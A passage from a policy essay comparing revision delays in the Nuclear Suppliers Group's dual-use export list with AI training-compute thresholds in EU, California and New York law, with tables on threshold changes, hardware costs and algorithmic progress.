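| Estonia, Lithuania and Malta admitted to the group | May 2004 | August 2014 | 10.2 |
| Five-axis wording for machine tools | June 2005 | August 2014 | 9.1 |
| New test standard for measuring machines | December 2009 | August 2014 | 4.6 |
| Changes agreed in Seattle | June 2012 | August 2014 | 2.1 |
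| Changes agreed in Prague | June 2013 | August 2014 | 1.1 |
| Certain heavy-water columns deleted | June 2017 | August 2023 | 6.2 |
| Changes agreed in Warsaw | June 2022 | August 2023 | 1.2 |

The nine-year delay did little harm, because the bureau regarded the five-axis wording as a clarification that did not widen the American control. The longest delay caused over-capture that had nothing to do with technology, because American exporters still needed nuclear licences for some sales to three countries for ten years after those countries joined the group.

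Commercial interest is a more likely explanation for the speed of the oscilloscope change, the quickest on record here, than a general tendency for governments to relax controls faster than they tighten them. The bureau expected that change to remove more than a tenth of its licence applications. The control on heavy-water columns took longer to relax, and few exporters can have been waiting to sell columns for exchanging hydrogen isotopes between water and hydrogen sulphide.

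The sources point to different start dates for those columns. The American rule, as excerpted in WTTL's *Commerce Control List Nuclear Suppliers Group Update*, refers to the plenaries of 2019 and 2022, but the IAEA's text marks the entry as unused since 23 June 2017. The bureau seems to have counted from the plenary that closed the three-year cycle, which would make the lag 4.2 years.

Sources also give different dates for the deletion of ammonia synthesis converters, another kind of heavy-water equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists it among the changes of 2012, but the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Czech Republic* (2013) marks the entry "No longer used – since 14 June 2013". Both dates are probably right, because governments agreed to the deletion in Seattle and it took effect in the consolidated list on the last day of the Prague plenary,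 when the review ended.

The 2014 rule also seems to have missed a revision to the entry for measuring machines. It updated the entry to the 2009 wording, which limits the error along a single axis. By November 2013, the IAEA had published a replacement that uses the error in three dimensions for machines with three or more axes. The bureau's explanation of the rule does not mention this replacement.

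### The European Union and the United Nations

Six weeks after the American rule, King's College London's *US adopts updated NSG control list* (2014) criticized the EU for falling behind and the UN for not updating the lists it used for sanctions on Iran and North Korea. The EU updated its list in December 2014, two and a half years after the Seattle meeting and a year and a half after the Prague meeting, but only about four months after the United States.

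Even a short gap can put exporters at a disadvantage. Between August and December, an American maker of an unlimited 1,000-hertz drive could need a licence for a sale that a European competitor could make without one. King's College London also pointed out that companies working in several countries had to keep track of different lists. Such gaps are not inevitable, since the American and European lists dropped oscilloscopes on the same day in 1997. The EU's 2025 amendments drew on the group's July 2024 list, a lag of at most a year and a half.

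### Noticing, agreeing and enacting

These figures measure only the last part of the revision lag. Before a government can enact a change, someone has to notice that an entry is out of date, and then 48 governments have to agree on how to change it.

The fundamental review and the consultations on oscilloscopes each took three years to reach agreement. Changes made in the normal yearly cycle may take less, but the group does not publish the dates of proposals, so the time they take is not known.

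The delay before governments notice that a threshold needs changing is the hardest to measure and may be the longest. The threshold for high-velocity guns stayed at 2 kilometres a second from 1992 until 2013, when governments lowered it to 1.5. They may have known for years that slower guns were useful in weapons research, or they may have realised it only during the review.

Composite tubes give a better measure of how long revision takes, because the group's documents show when the entry became unsuitable. During the fundamental review, governments raised the largest centrifuge diameter on the trigger list from 400 to 650 millimetres. In 2012 they made the same change to the dual-use entry for filament-winding machines, which make tubes from carbon and similar fibres. They did not change the entry for the tubes until July 2023. For about ten years, a machine that could wind a tube 500 millimetres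 wide was on the dual-use list while the tube was not. A tube made specially for a centrifuge would still have come under the trigger list, so the gap mattered mainly for tubes that a seller could describe as ordinary industrial goods.

This mismatch arose because governments had changed one number and overlooked another that depended on it, not because of a new product. Neither the annual plenaries nor the new expert group corrected it for a decade. The United States took 14 months to enact the Prague decisions. In this case, at least, noticing the problem and agreeing on a fix took far longer than the legal work usually does.

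### What the review changed

The IAEA's circular of November 2013 shows the old and new wording of each entry side by side. The review made 25 changes to equipment and materials on the dual-use list, not counting changes to software and definitions or purely editorial changes. The table classifies each by its main effect.

| Main effect | Number | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold moved to cover more products | 7 | Maraging steel, copper vapour lasers, high-velocity guns, filament-winding machines, hydrogen distillation columns, firing sets and portable pulse generators, frequency changers |
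| Threshold moved to cover fewer products | 0 | – |
| Wording extended to more types of product | 7 | Crucibles, lithium separation equipment, high-speed cameras, shock pressure gauges, high-speed pulse generators, neutron generators, explosives |
| Measure changed | 4 | Measuring machines, radioactive materials for neutron sources, mass spectrometers, pressure transducers |
| Item added | 6 | Rhenium cylinders, carbon monoxide lasers, scroll pumps and compressors, vessels for containing test explosions, micro-firing units, striplines |
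| Item deleted | 1 | Ammonia synthesis converters |

Twenty of the 25 changes widened the controls, and governments did not relax a single threshold. Some of the new numbers were only slightly stricter, while others brought in much smaller equipment:

| Entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Maraging steel, tensile strength | 2,050 megapascals or more | 1,950 or more |
| Copper vapour lasers, average power | 40 watts or more | 30 or more |
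| High-velocity guns, projectile speed | 2 km/s or more | 1.5 or more |
| Filament-winding machines, tube diameter | 75 to 400 mm | 75 to 650 mm |
| Filament-winding machines, tube length | 600 mm or more | 300 mm or more |
| Hydrogen distillation columns, internal diameter | 1 m or more | 30 cm or more |
| Hydrogen distillation columns, effective length | 5 m or more | 4 m or more |
| Portable pulse generators, weight | Less than 25 kg | Less than 30 kg |

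The smallest distillation column under control after 2013 has about 7 per cent of the working volume of the smallest one controlled before. The weight limit for pulse generators rose from 25 to 30 kilograms, which also widened the control because the limit is a maximum. Governments widened the same entry further by dropping the requirement for a dust-tight enclosure.

When governments change what a control measures, comparing the old and new limits is not enough to show whether the control has become stricter. For a measuring machine with three axes and a measured length of half a metre, the old limit was an error of 1.75 micrometres along one axis. The new limit is about 2.3 micrometres, but it applies to the error in any direction within the machine's working space, which is usually larger than the error along one axis. Watts and colleagues had wanted such a volumetric measure for machine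 tools in 2009 but found no standard in wide use. A standard did exist for measuring machines, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted it.

The entry for radioactive materials changed in a different way, from physical properties to a list of names. The old entry covered materials that emit alpha particles and have a half-life between 10 days and 200 years. The new one names 21 isotopes that suit a particular kind of neutron source. A licensing officer can look up a name more easily than judge a physical property, but governments have to revise the list if they later find that they left an isotope out.

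The single deletion loosened controls less than it appears to, because the trigger list still covered converters specially designed or prepared for making heavy water by the ammonia process. The deleted entry probably duplicated that control, since it described equipment connected to a heavy-water exchange column.

### Commercial progress or new knowledge

A review of every entry after eighteen years relaxed no thresholds. A steel of 2,000 megapascals, a laser of 35 watts and a gun that fires at 1.7 kilometres a second all came under control for the first time, and none of them is an advance on products that were already on the list. This suggests that revision is not mainly a process in which ordinary products pass a threshold, industry complains and governments raise it, as a common account holds. If it were, the review should have relaxed many thresholds.

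The changes fit better with the view that governments had learned more about what a weapons programme could use. The group's explanation for the composite tubes directly supports this, since it refers to centrifuge sizes, not the tube market. King's College London wrote in 2014 that proliferators were continuing their programmes with technologies that the lists had not covered before the review. The ten explosives that governments added by name, and the neutron generators that use deuterium without tritium, also look like the result of better knowledge of weapons.

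The 2013 circular gives the old and new texts but not the reasons for the changes, so readers have to infer the motive for most of them from their content. Lower thresholds might also reflect caution, or a compromise among governments that already had different national rules.

Some of the widening was also a response to new technology. The review extended the camera entry to solid-state cameras that take a single very fast picture, and to plug-in units that improve a camera's performance. It named photonic velocimeters, which measure the speed of a surface with laser light, alongside older instruments for the same measurement. It also covered firing sets triggered by lasers. In these cases a newer product could do the same job as a listed one but fall outside its description. The review therefore widened the entries, whereas in the common account technical progress leads to higher thresholds.

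Both causes apply to the change in the frequency changer entry, because the governments widened it just as better drives had become common in factories. One weakness of the tally is that it counts this change, which affected whole ranges of industrial drives, the same as one that added hollow rhenium cylinders. Measured by the trade affected, the frequency changer revision might outweigh all the other changes together.

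The systematic review also covers only one period in the list's history. Commercial progress was the main reason for removing oscilloscopes in 1997, and several old criteria for machine tools, such as spindle wobble, have disappeared since 1992, although the 6-micrometre accuracy figure remains. The list's history therefore provides some support for the claim that revisions followed the market, but the systematic review, which should have been the best test of that claim, provides very little.

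Changes since 2013 have been more mixed. By 2019 governments had added assemblies for producing tritium, deleted the water and hydrogen sulphide columns, and limited one control on purification systems to those that handle hydrogen isotopes. The 2022 Warsaw plenary revised the diameter range in two entries for rotor-making equipment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export regulations revised to reflect nuclear group changes*. The group's published reasons for the four entries changed in 2023 and 2025 concern consistency between entries, new production methods and more accurate descriptions of the equipment. None of them mentions that a product had become widely available.

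### The end-use clause

Even when an entry is out of date, the catch-all clause requires a licence for unlisted goods that may be intended for a nuclear explosive. The dual-use guidelines had no such general rule for their first twelve years, until governments added the clause at the Göteborg plenary in 2004.

Before 2012, for example, the dual-use list had no entry for scroll pumps, so a sale to an ordinary factory needed no licence under the list. The catch-all clause still applied if the exporter or its government had reason to think the pump was for a weapons programme. Once governments listed the pumps, officials could review every export of a pump that met the entry's conditions, including sales that raised no suspicion.

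The clause is weaker than a listing in two other ways. First, under the basic principle for listed goods, governments should refuse sales for nuclear explosives and for nuclear plants outside IAEA safeguards. The catch-all clause mentions only explosives, so it might not cover an unlisted part for an unsafeguarded enrichment plant unless somebody can connect the plant to a weapon. Second, governments have agreed that if one of them refuses to export a listed item, the others will consult it before approving the same sale. For unlisted goods, the guidelines only encourage governments to share information about refusals, so a buyer may find a second supplier whose government has not heard of the first refusal.

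The clause does not reduce over-capture. An exporter whose ordinary product has crossed an outdated threshold still needs a licence, even for an innocent customer, until governments change the entry or simplify the licensing procedure.

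## Training-compute thresholds and what overtakes them

The Nuclear Suppliers Group wrote a separate specification for each kind of equipment on its dual-use list. Laws on the most capable AI models mostly rely on a single control parameter, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26.

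### How to count operations

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In training it processes text in short pieces called tokens, and software adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. This takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. For N parameters and D tokens, the total is roughly

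C = 6ND

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that V3, a model it released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and that the main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold.

A developer can check the result against its hardware use. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours. In that time, chips rated at 10^15 operations a second could perform 10^25 operations. This matches the result if the chips ran at a third of their rated speed, which is plausible.

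Most developers publish less than this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the compute behind well-known models, puts the training compute of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. It worked backwards from comments that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so its range is wide, from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26. Its range for Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so that model could be above or below California's threshold. An exporter can read an oscilloscope's sampling rate from a data sheet, but a regulator usually has to ask the developer how much compute a model took.

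Legislators chose training compute as the measure mainly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it while planning a run, before there is a model to test. Large runs are also so expensive that a high threshold exempts universities and small firms without having to name them. Supporters of California's law argued that it would apply only to companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training, according to a California Legislature analysis.

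Rental prices are roughly consistent with this. In October 2026 the cloud company Lambda listed Nvidia's H100 chip at $3.99 an hour, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. If each chip runs at 40 per cent of a peak of about 10^15 operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations takes 69 million chip-hours and costs about $280 million. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $28 million, which many more companies can afford.

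### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | In force, with fines since August 2026 | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 | State legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | State legislature |

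The EU law puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent (European Commission, *Article 51*, as amended up to 27 July 2026). Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, according to a consultation document reproduced by Open Future (2025). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

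California's threshold counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), and includes later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), according to PolicyRisk. All developers above the threshold must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to a California Assembly analysis. Most of the other duties, according to Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology will advise legislators on redefining the law's scope, but it cannot change the compute threshold.

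New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act will require disclosures, risk documents and incident reports much like California's. The original version covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version adopts California's definition and drops the cost condition.

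That condition would have narrowed the law's coverage as hardware became cheaper. If a training run of 10^26 operations costs $280 million now and the price of computation falls by a third each year, the same run would cost less than $100 million in about two and a half years, and the law would no longer cover it. Without a cost condition, cheaper hardware brings more developers under the law.

The United States had a federal threshold for fifteen months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Commerce Department could revise both numbers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A few days earlier, the department had announced export controls on the most powerful models, again with a threshold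 of 10^26, but it abandoned them that May, before companies had to comply.

### Cheaper hardware

Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more computing performance each year, according to Epoch AI. The 90 per cent confidence interval is 36 to 66 per cent. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimate uses purchase prices and the speeds on chip makers' specification sheets, so the gain in a real training run may differ.

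By the crossing-time formula from the discussion of control parameters, a developer whose fixed budget buys 10^25 operations today could buy 10^26 in 5.8 years at that rate, or between 4.5 and 7.5 years across the confidence interval. But leading developers do not have fixed budgets. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute they use to train their largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. When compute grows fivefold a year, the same tenfold increase takes 1.4 years. So far, models have crossed the thresholds mainly because developers spent more, and less because chips became cheaper.

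Renting chips, however, has recently become more expensive. One-year rental prices for the H100 had risen by 40 per cent by spring 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, because demand for AI services had outrun supply. Amazon raised one of its prepaid rates by another 15 per cent between August and October. A small company may therefore have found a training run of 10^25 operations harder to afford in 2026 than in 2025, even though new chips were better value.

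### Better algorithms

Algorithmic progress lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Most published estimates of its speed are close together, but the full range is very wide. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, collects three estimates of the yearly reduction in compute needed: a factor of 2.8 (equivalent to halving every eight months), a factor of 3, and a guess of 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives 3.5.

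Anson Ho, who worked on some of the earlier estimates, now thinks they are too low. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. The earlier estimates did not fully count improvements in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers train it to follow instructions and solve problems. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate. It tracks the model that reached each capability level with the least compute, then averages the trends using subjective weights.

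The data are poor because companies rarely disclose compute, benchmarks (standard tests of ability) become too easy within a few years, and some trend lines are based on a handful of models. Ho reports that one method can produce absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold improvement per year, and concedes that the true rate could be as low as a ninth of the estimate in one of Ho's own papers.

If a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement halves every eight months, it will need 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP after two years, or three halvings. If the cost of each operation also halves in that time, the total cost falls sixteenfold. The next table repeats the calculation for different rates of algorithmic progress, assuming that hardware improves by 49 per cent a year and the first run costs $280 million.

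| Algorithmic progress per year | Compute needed after two years | Cost after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's interval) | 2.5 × 10^25 | $32 million | 3.3 years |
| 2.8× (halving every eight months) | 1.25 × 10^25 | $16 million | 2.2 years |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 10^24 | $1.3 million | 1 year |
| 50× (high end of Ho's interval) | 4 × 10^22 | $50,000 | 7 months |

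The last row is suspect because it implies that a small start-up could soon match a run that only a few companies can afford today. But even in the first row, a capability that California's law now covers would drop below the EU threshold in just over three years.

Better methods therefore cause under-capture, while cheaper hardware causes over-capture by bringing more ordinary models over the threshold. Both happen at once in AI and require opposite corrections.

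### Whether the gains depend on scale

All these figures are based on the assumption that an algorithmic improvement saves the same proportion of compute in every run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper that Ho discusses, casts doubt on this. It compares the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 gives a total gain of more than 20,000 times, or 2.23 times a year. Most of that gain comes from the switch to the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

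If that is right, much of the measured progress came from running a few old ideas at larger scale. Developers with little compute would gain less from those ideas, and the compute needed for a given capability would fall more slowly the smaller it became. Progress might also slow if companies stopped building larger models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by a University of Chicago team, found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, so secret work on a small cluster may not be able to replace them.

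But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the result at 10^23 is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Ho also points out that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which the scale explanation does not account for. Better data probably explains at least part of that improvement. Companies now filter their training text heavily, generate more of it with other models, and spend billions of dollars on it.

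The dispute matters more for forecasts of what a hobbyist could train than for the existing laws. Training runs of 10^25 and 10^26 operations are already large, so developers near the legal thresholds should get most of the benefit of methods that work best at scale.

### Capability outside the count

Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which a model attempts problems and the software rewards successful answers. The EU and California both include this work in their compute totals, but it has weakened the link between training compute and capability. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was a large model that many people found disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-5, released that August, used less training compute because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software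 progress*. On some benchmarks, reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) were as large an improvement as the Transformer architecture.

Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. The developer of a distilled model has to count the compute used to train it and, in the EU, to generate its training data, but probably not the compute somebody else used to train the teacher. A company could therefore get much of the value of a training run above the threshold while reporting one well below it.

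Fine-tuning raises a similar problem. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the EU holds a company responsible for a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the relevant compute threshold. For systemic risk, a third is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. When the Commission's AI Office set this rule, it knew of no modification that large. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model just above 10^25 FLOP, that is less than a thirtieth of the compute needed to make the modifying company responsible. The original developer still has duties, but it may not know about the changes.

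*Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing regimes and found that they all attach their duties to training alone, so none counts the compute used to run a finished model. Yet a user can often get better answers by letting a model work for longer or by generating many attempts and choosing the best. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has also fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). At that rate, a result that costs $100 now would cost between $1 and $4 in two years.

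A regulator that tests a model with little computation may therefore miss what a customer can do with much more. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that dangerous amounts of computation at the time of use might require large clusters, which are easier to watch. That would limit the problem, but a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few, so the limit may not hold for long.

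### Staying below a threshold

There seems to be no documented case of a developer keeping a training run below a legal threshold to avoid regulation. DeepSeek-V3's training compute was well below 10^25 FLOP, but the company released the model before the EU duties applied, and American limits on chip exports gave it another reason to use less compute. OpenAI's decision to train GPT-5 with less compute also has an ordinary technical explanation.

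*Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four ways to stay under a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute when the model runs. A developer that used them would be harder to spot than the makers of 599-hertz drives, who advertise their limit. Compute is cumulative under the EU law, though, so a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 operations and later resumes training will cross the threshold.

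### How many models the thresholds cover

Epoch AI's list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP had 33 entries in 2025. It believes the first model to exceed 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Extrapolating from past trends, Epoch AI expected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Those figures cover only models notable enough for its database, so the totals could be higher.

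*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) separately forecast, with 90 per cent confidence, that there would be between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. It also forecast that the number of models added would rise each year. By contrast, a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

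These forecasts assume that developers keep increasing compute much as they did before 2025, and GPT-5 is a reason for caution about that. The forecasts are also hard to check against what has happened since, because developers disclose little. But more models will almost certainly pass the thresholds. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the following months.

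More models mean more work for officials. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). If it stays that size, Kumar and Manning's forecast implies three to eight models per person by the end of 2028, though developers will have withdrawn some older ones by then.

### Raising or lowering the EU number

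By July 2025, France and Germany were already pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for developers to rebut the presumption, presumably a fuller one than the Act's existing provision for exceptional cases. In November, the industry group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that a package of amendments did not raise the threshold, which it called "outdated" (Euronews, 2025).

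The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act that the European Parliament or the member states can block. It listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April it had not committed to changing it. The amended law of July 2026 keeps the threshold at 10^25.

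Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, argues instead that a threshold meant to prevent the training of dangerous models has to come down if better algorithms let developers train them with less compute. Barnett is writing about a ban on training runs above a certain size, not the EU's reporting duties, but the reasoning applies to any threshold meant to track danger.

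Whether the EU threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. Negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. If they wanted to cover a fixed level of capability, and the compute needed for it has halved every eight months, the threshold should have fallen to about 4.4 × 10^23 by now. If they wanted to cover only models near the frontier, where compute has grown fivefold a year, it should have risen to about 1.25 × 10^27, which is about 2,800 times higher. The Act leaves the direction unsettled. It directs the Commission to adjust the threshold for algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, so that it reflects "the state of the art", but does not mention that these can call for opposite adjustments.

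### Compute as a first filter

Two works from 2024 set out the main positions on whether these laws should use compute at all. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available measure for deciding which models to examine more closely, because it correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They accept that it is an imperfect proxy for risk, so they think a threshold should trigger notification, testing and risk assessment, and the results should determine what precautions the developer takes. They also want regulators to update the threshold and add other measures over time.

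Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, is much more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Smaller models often outperform larger ones, and techniques applied after the main training run can add much capability for little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Hooker's view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which would make fixed numbers likely to fail.

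Both sides accept that compute is a rough guide and that a threshold left unchanged for years will become outdated, which narrows their disagreement. A first filter can tolerate false alarms if the duties it triggers are light, since the developer of a harmless model then only has to write some reports. Misses are more serious, because nobody has to examine a model below the threshold. The case for using a threshold as a first filter therefore depends on how often models that deserve scrutiny fall below it, and on whether regulators correct the number when that happens.

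Evidence since 2024 has mostly supported Hooker on both points. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3 and released it in January 2025, months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. The two models performed broadly alike. Unless the extra training was far larger than DeepSeek's account suggests, R1 also stayed below 10^25. A model close to the frontier therefore fell outside the EU's presumption before the duties began to apply. The Commission has so far left the threshold unchanged, although it has the power to change it and governments have urged it to do so.

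Heim and Koessler's case has held up better for the companies that reach a capability first. They still tend to use very large amounts of compute, so the filter should usually catch them, and the Commission can designate a model like R1 individually. The California and New York definitions include no such power. A threshold could then serve as an early warning, giving regulators time to examine the first model with a dangerous capability before others could reproduce it below the limit. For a first model at 10^26 and a limit of 10^25, they would have about two years if the compute needed halves every eight months, and one year on Ho's best guess.

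## Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

The argument for applying the nuclear record to AI is that a machine tool's accuracy and a model's training compute are both numbers that stand in for a danger nobody can measure directly. Technology overtakes such numbers, and governments take years to agree on new ones, so a compute threshold in an AI treaty will fail unless the treaty provides for changing it.

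The conclusion is probably right, but the nuclear record supports the reasoning less than it seems to. A negotiator who relied on that record could also misjudge whether to raise or lower the threshold.

### How closely the numbers follow the danger

Many numbers on the dual-use list describe what one particular process needs. The 650-millimetre limit for composite tubes comes from the size of centrifuges, and an engineer who knows the centrifuge can say whether a tube would fit it. Nobody can make a comparable judgment about training compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model, and suggest low limits for that reason.

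A compute threshold has more in common with the old American limits on computers than with the nuclear list. The GAO noted in 1998 that a rating in Mtops gave a machine's theoretical speed, not its performance on a given application. Training compute likewise measures the computation that goes into a model, and evaluators have to test the finished model to learn what it can do. Nuclear and compute thresholds are both proxies, but a compute threshold is a looser one from the day governments adopt it.

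### Overtaken numbers and slow governments

Commercial technology has overtaken only some of the limits on the nuclear dual-use list. Digital oscilloscopes, fast factory drives and five-axis machines spread because they had many ordinary customers. But the 6-micrometre accuracy limit has stayed in place for three decades, and the review that ended in 2013 relaxed no thresholds. Training compute belongs with the technologies that spread, because AI companies compete to use more of it.

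There is stronger evidence that agreement is slow. Any of 48 governments can block a change to the nuclear list, and the entry for composite tubes went uncorrected for ten years. But delay has other causes too. The European Commission can change its compute threshold without a new law and has not done so, perhaps because those who want a change disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

### Why a compute threshold should move both ways

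A centrifuge of a given design needs the same tubes and motor frequency today as it did in 1992, so commercial progress mostly makes a fixed control catch more products it was not meant to cover. The compute needed for a given AI capability falls as algorithms improve, so a fixed compute threshold also misses more of the models it was meant to cover. Regulators therefore have reason to raise the threshold as hardware gets cheaper and to lower it as algorithms improve.

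Goodman and colleagues placed a sensible threshold for computers between two bounds: what ordinary buyers could already get and what dangerous work needed. For a fixed nuclear process, only the lower bound moves. For AI, the lower bound rises while the upper bound falls. Let r be the factor between them at the start, g the yearly growth in what ordinary buyers can get, and a the factor by which the need shrinks each year. The bounds meet after

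t = ln(r) / (ln(1 + g) + ln(a))

years. If the need never changes, a is 1 and this is the crossing-time formula used for machine tools. The table assumes an invented starting gap of 100.

| Case | Growth in what ordinary buyers get | Yearly fall in the need | Years until the bounds meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly improving industrial product | 5% | None | 94 |
| Quickly improving industrial product | 20% | None | 25 |
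| Compute, cheaper hardware only | 49% | None | 12 |
| Compute, need halving every eight months | 49% | 2.8-fold | 3.2 |
| Compute, Ho's best guess for algorithms | 49% | 10-fold | 1.7 |

Once the upper and lower bounds on a threshold meet, revising it more often cannot help, and governments must either control something else or accept a threshold that covers too much or too little. The model is too pessimistic if leading companies keep their best methods secret, because the compute needed then falls for them well before it falls for everyone else.

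Governments can have reason to widen nuclear controls even if the needs of weapons work are fixed. Of the 25 changes in the 2013 review, 20 widened the controls. Some of these probably reflected better knowledge of weapons work, and others covered new products that could do a listed product's job. In 2023 governments lowered the pressure limit for hydrogen distillation columns, citing new ways of making heavy water. That is the closest nuclear equivalent to algorithmic progress, because both the process and the equipment it needed had changed. A government can also use a different process, as Iraq did when it enriched uranium with electromagnets as well as centrifuges.

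Nuclear controls also suffer from under-capture, but it grows far more slowly than it does with AI compute thresholds. After roughly two decades of controls, the 2013 review cut the working volume of the smallest controlled distillation column about fourteenfold, the largest such change it made. If the compute needed for an AI capability halves every eight months, it falls fourteenfold in about two and a half years. AI regulators therefore have to expect a new gap every year, while governments controlling nuclear exports had time to discover gaps one at a time.

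### Exports, activities and suppliers

The dual-use list controls sales across a border, while a compute threshold controls work that a developer does at home. A licensing officer knows the buyer and destination as well as the machine, and can apply a stricter limit to some countries than to others, as the United States did for oscilloscopes after 1997. A domestic training run has no foreign buyer, so the regulator lacks that information and depends on what the developer reports.

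A training compute threshold has one clear advantage over the American limits on computers. Those limits applied to each machine separately, so buyers could get around them by linking many small machines together. Training compute adds up the operations on every chip in the run, so splitting the work among machines does not reduce the total.

Enforcing a limit on training would probably still require control of the chips. The MIRI draft would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 such chips at about $500,000 in 2025. If each runs at 40 per cent of 10^15 operations a second, together they can perform 10^22 operations in 18 days and 10^24 in about five years, which is a long time to hide a training run. But if the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months,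 in two years the same 16 chips could train a model to match today's 10^24-operation model in about seven months. The limit on chips would therefore need revision too, even though it measures performance rather than the number of chips.

AI chips are easier to track than machine tools because their supply chain is concentrated. In 2009, Taiwan alone had 22 companies making five-axis machine tools, and it was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But the history of computer export controls shows the risk of relying on that concentration. According to GAO testimony from May 2000, American firms and their subsidiaries dominated the world market for powerful computers, yet the US government had concluded that it could not control exports of them. The government did not generally control processors and other parts, so foreign buyers could assemble the computers themselves.

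### American computer thresholds from 1994 to 2006

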